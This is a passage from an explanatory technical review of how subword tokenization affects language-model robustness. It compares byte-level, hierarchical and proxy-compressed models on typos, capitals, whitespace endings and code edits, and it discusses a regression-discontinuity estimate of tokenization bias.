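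All of these figures come from a small number of original questions. In each language, one question is worth 2.5 percentage points, and many of the edited versions share the same original, so they are not independent tests. The models are also base models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to chat systems.

### The effect of a single vocabulary entry

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) isolates a much smaller part of the tokenizer. It estimates how the probability a model gives to a string, such as "hello", would change if the string were not in the vocabulary and the tokenizer had to split it.

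Comparing strings that are in the vocabulary with strings that aren't would give the wrong estimate of tokenization's effect. The strings in the vocabulary are more frequent, so a model would predict them better even if tokenization had no effect. Training a second model without a given string in its vocabulary would work, but repeating this for many strings would take a lot of compute.

Lesci and colleagues solve this with regression discontinuity, a method from the social sciences. Suppose a school gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 80 on a test. Students who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their later results is probably due to the scholarship. BPE has a similar cutoff at the vocabulary size the developer chose in advance, say 32,000. The 31,990th entry and the string that would have been the 32,010th have almost the same frequency, but only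 the earlier one gets its own token.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run BPE far past the intended size, to 320,000 entries, and record the order in which it adds them.
2. Keep the first 32,000 and train a model with that vocabulary.
3. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to each string near the cutoff in the places where it occurs. For a string outside the vocabulary, multiply the probabilities of its pieces.
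4. Fit a line to these averages that may jump at the cutoff.

The fitted equation is

Y = α + β × rank/1000 + ψ × W + error,

where Y is the average log-probability, rank is the string's position in the order, and W is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 if it isn't. The slope β accounts for any gradual change along the list. The jump ψ is the effect of having a token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary averaged a log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside it averaged −10.60. The difference of 2.88 corresponds to a factor of e²·⁸⁸ ≈ 17.8 in probability, which the paper reports as up to 17 times. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

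Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would have no jump, because the probability of a text would not depend on how the tokenizer splits it. An untrained model that gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a jump of about 10.4 in log-probability, because a string with one token gets 1/32,000 and a string with two gets the square of that. By this measure, training removed almost three quarters of the initial jump in the small model and about nine tenths in the large one.

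More training doesn't seem to remove the rest of the gap. In the small model, the gap fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000. It was also about the same in models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it may not disappear as models get larger. The probabilities of strings without their own token also varied more from one context to another.

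Because the string is held constant, this is direct evidence that models do not learn some equivalences between token sequences in training. But the effect applies to strings near the cutoff, which are rare in a vocabulary of 32,000, and the models were small and trained only on English. It also concerns how likely a model is to write a string rather than how well it reads one. A similar penalty could apply if the model had to reproduce a misspelling.

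## Models that read bytes

TokSuite's only byte-level model handled English typing errors no better than the subword models did, but it had trained on much less text. Other teams have compared the two kinds of model under more equal conditions.

A byte-level model reads text as bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, ␣low is one token and the typo ␣lwo is three. As bytes, they are [32, 108, 111, 119] and [32, 108, 119, 111], the same four numbers with the last two swapped.

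### What the tokenization explanation predicts

Several of the problems described so far should disappear in a byte-level model. Each string has only one encoding, so non-canonical splits can't occur. "hello" and " hello" no longer have separate vocabulary entries, because they are the same five bytes with or without a space byte (32) in front. Every digit is its own symbol, so adding a digit to the start of a number doesn't regroup the rest. A prompt that stops at "natural language processin" is no longer evidence against "g", because the training text contains those bytes wherever it contains "natural language processing".

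Typing errors, capitals and odd spacing should harm a byte model less, though they may still do some harm. A capital letter is still a different byte from its lowercase form (H is 72 and h is 104), but English has only 26 such pairs, and each occurs so often that a model should learn them well. A subword model has to learn the same relationship for thousands of words, many of them rare.

The explanation doesn't predict that byte-level models will be indifferent to wording. "Weak" is still a different word from "week", capitals can still show emphasis, and a line break between examples can still mean something different from a question mark. A typing error also removes information, whatever units the model reads. Some loss of accuracy in a byte-level model is therefore no evidence against the explanation. The useful quantity is the difference between the two kinds of model:

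effect of tokenization ≈ drop in the subword model − drop in the byte-level model.

This works only if the models are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange because bytes make sequences so much longer.

### From plain bytes to patches

The simplest design gives an ordinary transformer bytes instead of tokens. ByT5 works this way, and Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, says it is robust to errors in individual characters. The drawback is the computation needed to process every byte.

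In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) estimate the compute needed to process a text by multiplying the sequence length by the number of parameters. Their longest documents have 16,384 bytes, or about 4,000 tokens or 2,700 words. The table applies this estimate to their largest models and, for comparison, to a hypothetical plain byte model.

| Design | Length × parameters (billions) | Cost (trillions) |
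|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 4,000 × 7.0 | 28 |
| Plain bytes, same network | 16,384 × 7.0 | 115 |
| Bytes grouped by word | 2,700 × 9.2 + 2 × 19,084 × 0.055 | 27 |

The estimate leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the square of the sequence length, so plain bytes would need even more computation than estimated.

The last row is Neitemeier and colleagues' own design. A large network processes one vector per word, and two small networks handle the bytes:

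1. A fixed rule cuts the text after each run of whitespace, so a space belongs to the word before it.
2. A small encoder reads the bytes of each word and condenses them into one vector.
3. The large network processes these vectors and produces a vector that predicts the next word.
4. A small decoder writes that word one byte at a time, until it produces a marker for the end of the word.

The two small networks process every byte plus one marker per word, which gives the 19,084 in the table. The design needs no word vocabulary because the encoder computes a vector from whatever letters a word contains, so a misspelling can get a vector close to the correct word's. Splitting at whitespace doesn't suit Chinese, but the researchers got promising results with a rule from the Unicode standard that also finds word boundaries in languages without spaces.

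The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) cuts text into patches where the next byte is hard to predict. The usual measure of this difficulty is entropy,

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b),

summed over the 256 possible bytes b, where p(b) is the probability of each. After "doct", the next letter is almost certainly "o", so the entropy is close to 0. After a space, many letters are possible, so the entropy is high and a new patch is likely to start.

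H-Net learns where to cut while it trains. A component called the router compares the internal vectors of neighbouring bytes and cuts where they differ enough. In the version that Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, use, the probability of a boundary after byte t is

p = ½ (1 − cos(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)),

where x is a byte's internal vector and cos is the cosine similarity. The router places a boundary when p is at least 0.5, which means that the similarity is zero or negative. The main network then processes one vector per chunk, and further components turn its output back into bytes.

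### Whether patches bring boundary effects back

MegaByte, an earlier design, cuts text into patches of a fixed number of bytes, so an extra letter near the start shifts every later cut, just as an extra digit regroups a long number. When Neitemeier and colleagues cut the text every eight bytes in their own design, the model correctly predicted 82.6% of bytes, compared with 83.7% when it split at whitespace. They did not test how edits affected the eight-byte version.

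Flexible patches can also move when the text changes. Bao and colleagues found that their router almost always ended a chunk just before a space. If a text has a space after every letter, each letter becomes a separate chunk, and if the spaces are missing, the router loses its main cue for where to cut. Penalizing cuts at spaces reduced the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but mainly because accuracy on clean text fell from 72.9% to 58.5%. After correcting for guessing, the model kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy on noisy text than it had without the penalty.

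Bao and colleagues trained this router to reproduce a subword tokenizer's boundaries. An H-Net that learns its own boundaries may rely less on spaces.

Even when a boundary moves, the model computes a patch's vector from its bytes instead of looking it up in a table, as a token-based model does, so an unfamiliar patch doesn't depend on an untrained entry. The model can also use the bytes when it writes. In Neitemeier and colleagues' design, an unfinished word at the end of a prompt goes straight to the decoder, which completes it letter by letter. Given "The quick brown fox jumps over the la", their model continued with "zy dog", while the subword model repeated "la".

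### Comparisons with the same text and compute

Neitemeier and colleagues trained hierarchical and subword models at three sizes on the same 1.2 trillion bytes of English web text, matching the computation per document to within 5%. They built the 64,000-entry subword vocabulary from this text, so a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training data can't explain the subword models' errors.

They then altered the prompts of several multiple-choice tests by shuffling, replacing or deleting 10% of the characters in each word, or by putting everything in capitals. The hierarchical models lost less accuracy with every kind of edit and at every model size. The difference was largest for capitals, where the subword models lost three times as much accuracy. In one example, the hierarchical model continued the prompt "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" with "JUMPED OVER THE LAZY DOG", while the subword model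 continued it with "by John Updike".

The models' accuracy on the original questions explains little of the difference here, although a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more. On four of the tests, the published scores average 42.5% for the largest subword model and 40.8% for the hierarchical one. Guessing would score about 25%, so the subword model's lead over guessing was only about a tenth larger than the hierarchical model's.

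By the formula above, tokenization would account for about two thirds of the performance that the subword models lost because of capital letters. The main reservation is that matching the models' computation gave the largest hierarchical model about 30% more parameters. The extra parameters didn't make it better on the original questions, but they could have helped with the altered ones.

### Code with altered names and formatting

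*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write Python code. Each model trained on 100 billion symbols, either tokens or bytes, which kept the computation roughly equal. A token covered 3.7 bytes on average, so the byte-level model trained on about a quarter as much code.

They also trained "proxy" models, which combine the two approaches. These models received 90% of their training examples in compressed form, either as ordinary tokens or as the output of a small neural compression program, and the other 10% as bytes. In the tests, the models read and wrote only bytes.

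The robustness test changed function names, formatting, syntax or the wording of the task description. It created five versions of each problem for each kind of change, and a model got credit only if it solved all five. The table shows the results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Original problems solved (%) | All five versions solved (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 32.9 | 14.9 | 45 |
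| Byte-level | 26.2 | 18.7 | 71 |
| Proxy, trained with tokens | 32.9 | 19.1 | 58 |
| Proxy, trained with neural compression | 30.5 | 19.8 | 65 |

Requiring success on all five versions makes small instabilities look large. If a model had an independent 90% chance of solving each version, it would solve all five only 59% of the time, so the table doesn't show how much a typical edit lowers accuracy.

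The byte-level model also solved fewer of the original problems, and these may have been the easiest ones, which a model is more likely to solve in any form. The proxy model trained with tokens solved as many original problems as the subword model, so comparing those two provides a check. The proxy model kept 58% of its score, while the subword model kept 45%. The advantage of reading bytes is therefore 13 points in this comparison, instead of 26.

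The effects of different kinds of edits also fit the tokenization explanation. Changes to whitespace and indentation sharply reduced the subword model's score but had little effect on models that read bytes. Edits that changed the code's syntax reduced all the models' scores by a large share.

Zheng, Li and colleagues tested the end of the prompt separately. They removed any trailing whitespace, then added different combinations of spaces, tabs and line breaks, none of which changed the task. The table gives the percentage of 164 problems solved with some of these endings.

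| Added to the prompt | Subword | Byte-level | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.15 | 27.44 | 31.71 |
| Line break | 3.05 | 26.83 | 34.15 |
| Two line breaks | 0.00 | 28.05 | 31.10 |
| Line break and three spaces | 33.54 | 27.44 | 32.32 |
| Line break and four spaces | 25.61 | 27.44 | 32.32 |
| Average over all nine endings | 20.60 | 27.24 | 32.39 |

This is the partial token problem again. The code inside a Python function normally starts with a line break and four spaces, and tokenizers often combine the line break and some of those spaces into one token. A prompt that ends with only the line break stops inside that token.

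Three spaces probably did less harm than four because the tokenizer attaches the last space to the next word, so the indentation token ends after the third. The researchers don't discuss this difference. The byte-level model solved between 25.61% and 28.05% of the problems with every ending, as the explanation predicts. An exact repair of the prompts might also recover much of the subword model's lost accuracy.

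### Converting a subword model to bytes

Bao and colleagues used a different approach, which leaves most of the original model in place. They started with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and replaced the token embeddings with an H-Net encoder. They trained each converted model in three steps:

1. The encoder learned to produce, at the last byte of each token, a vector close to the original embedding of that token.
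2. The converted model learned to match the original model's predictions.
3. The router learned to place boundaries where the tokenizer would.

The resulting model reads bytes but still writes tokens. Further training produced a version that also writes bytes.

The researchers tested the models by adding five kinds of noise to HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the best of four continuations of a text. Their robustness score is the percentage of a model's advantage over random guessing that remains when the text is noisy.

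Reading bytes didn't make the models more robust overall. After they were converted to read bytes, Llama's score fell from 59.7 to 59.1 and Qwen's from 68.3 to 65.8. The version of Qwen that also writes bytes scored 53.4. On text in capitals, Llama's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 64.8% after conversion, the opposite of what Neitemeier and colleagues found.

The converted models may have inherited the original's weaknesses along with its abilities, because training rewarded the new encoder for reproducing the tokenizer's boundaries and the separate embeddings of its tokens. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that H-Net models clearly outperformed a token-level Llama 3.2 model on noisy text, but Bao and colleagues' results show that switching to bytes doesn't guarantee robustness.

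They next fine-tuned three versions of Llama with ten passes (epochs) through noisy HellaSwag training data. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent on text with spaces between the letters, and its overall robustness score.

| Test | Subword | Reads bytes, writes tokens | Reads and writes bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced letters, before fine-tuning | 46.62 | 48.78 | 32.32 |
| Spaced letters, after fine-tuning | 46.59 | 56.07 | 55.64 |
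| Robustness score, before fine-tuning | 59.7 | 59.1 | 48.5 |
| Robustness score, after fine-tuning | 68.7 | 69.9 | 69.0 |

On spaced letters, the subword model scored 46.62% before the fine-tuning and 46.59% after it, while both byte-reading versions improved to about 56%. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed vocabulary. That explanation is incomplete, because a subword tokenizer can represent each spaced letter as a token, and the router also cuts such text into single letters. The encoder, which carries information from byte to byte, may have learned to combine the letters before they reached the main network.

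After fine-tuning, the subword model caught up on the other kinds of noise. The three versions' overall scores were within about one point of each other, and the subword model did best on text with missing or repeated characters.

### The influence of training text

The fine-tuning results suggest that a subword model can become much more robust without a new tokenizer, and *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, character noise shifted a model's output by 0.30 on a scale where lower is better, and word noise shifted it by 0.17. Training on text with character noise reduced these shifts to 0.17 and 0.15. Training on text with word noise gave the same improvement, so the model became more robust to character noise without being trained on it.

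The same paper reports that character noise changes the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word noise at the same rate. This supports the idea that typing errors are especially disruptive to tokens, but part of the difference arises because character noise affects more words. If each character has a 10% chance of being altered, about 41% of five-letter words will contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas word noise at the same rate affects only 10% of words.

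How a model represents its tokens may also affect its sensitivity to typing errors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two models that use the GPT-2 tokenizer, one of which builds each token's embedding from its bytes. Both models split misspelled words into the same tokens, but the one with byte-based embeddings changed its predictions less. If this result holds, some of the harm comes from learning a separate embedding for each token, not from the number of tokens. The evidence is weak because the robustness test used only 110 pairs of prompts and a single training run of a model with 124 million parameters.

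Tests of models that read other small units or images of text broadly agree with the byte-level comparisons. *KOMBO* (2026) finds that, as typing errors increase, Korean models that read characters or parts of characters lose accuracy more gradually than those that read subwords. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares PIXEL, which reads text as an image, with BERT, an older subword model. At a typing error rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy on one task and 23.7% on another, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The errors made BERT's input almost 30% longer but hardly changed the length of PIXEL's.

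Very small models provide little evidence either way. Khadangi tested five byte-level designs with about 100 million parameters on HellaSwag. They scored between 28.6% and 30.3% on clean text, where guessing gives 25%, so changes to the text could lower their scores by only a few points. The study also had no subword model for comparison.

### Cost and scale

The largest byte-reading models in these studies have 14 billion parameters. Zheng, Li and colleagues found that at that size, the plain byte-level model still trailed the subword model when both used the same amount of computation. It solved 24.4% of the problems in one set of programming tasks, while the subword model solved 29.3%. The gap was smaller at half a billion parameters (15.9% and 17.7%), so increasing model size doesn't seem to remove the disadvantage.

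The proxy model trained with tokens caught up, and its score rose from 12.2% at the smallest size to 30.5% at the largest. The evidence for ordinary text is more limited. With 1.5 billion parameters, the subword model averaged 51.5% on nine language tests, compared with 50.3% for the proxy model and 48.2% for the byte-level model.

Converting an existing model avoids most of the training needed to build one from scratch. Bao and colleagues trained versions of Llama and Qwen to read and write bytes, using 125 billion bytes of data, and scores on standard tests fell by an average of 2 to 3 points. Other researchers are looking for better ways to divide the computation. *Byte Language Models* (2026) keeps every byte separate throughout the network but activates only part of the model for each one. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures how the best balance between training data and model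 size depends on the number of bytes in each unit.

Subword models can train more slowly than models that read bytes. When Neitemeier and colleagues continued training their English models on German text, the subword model's English vocabulary split the text into many short tokens. The hierarchical model still processed one vector per word and trained 1.9 times as fast.
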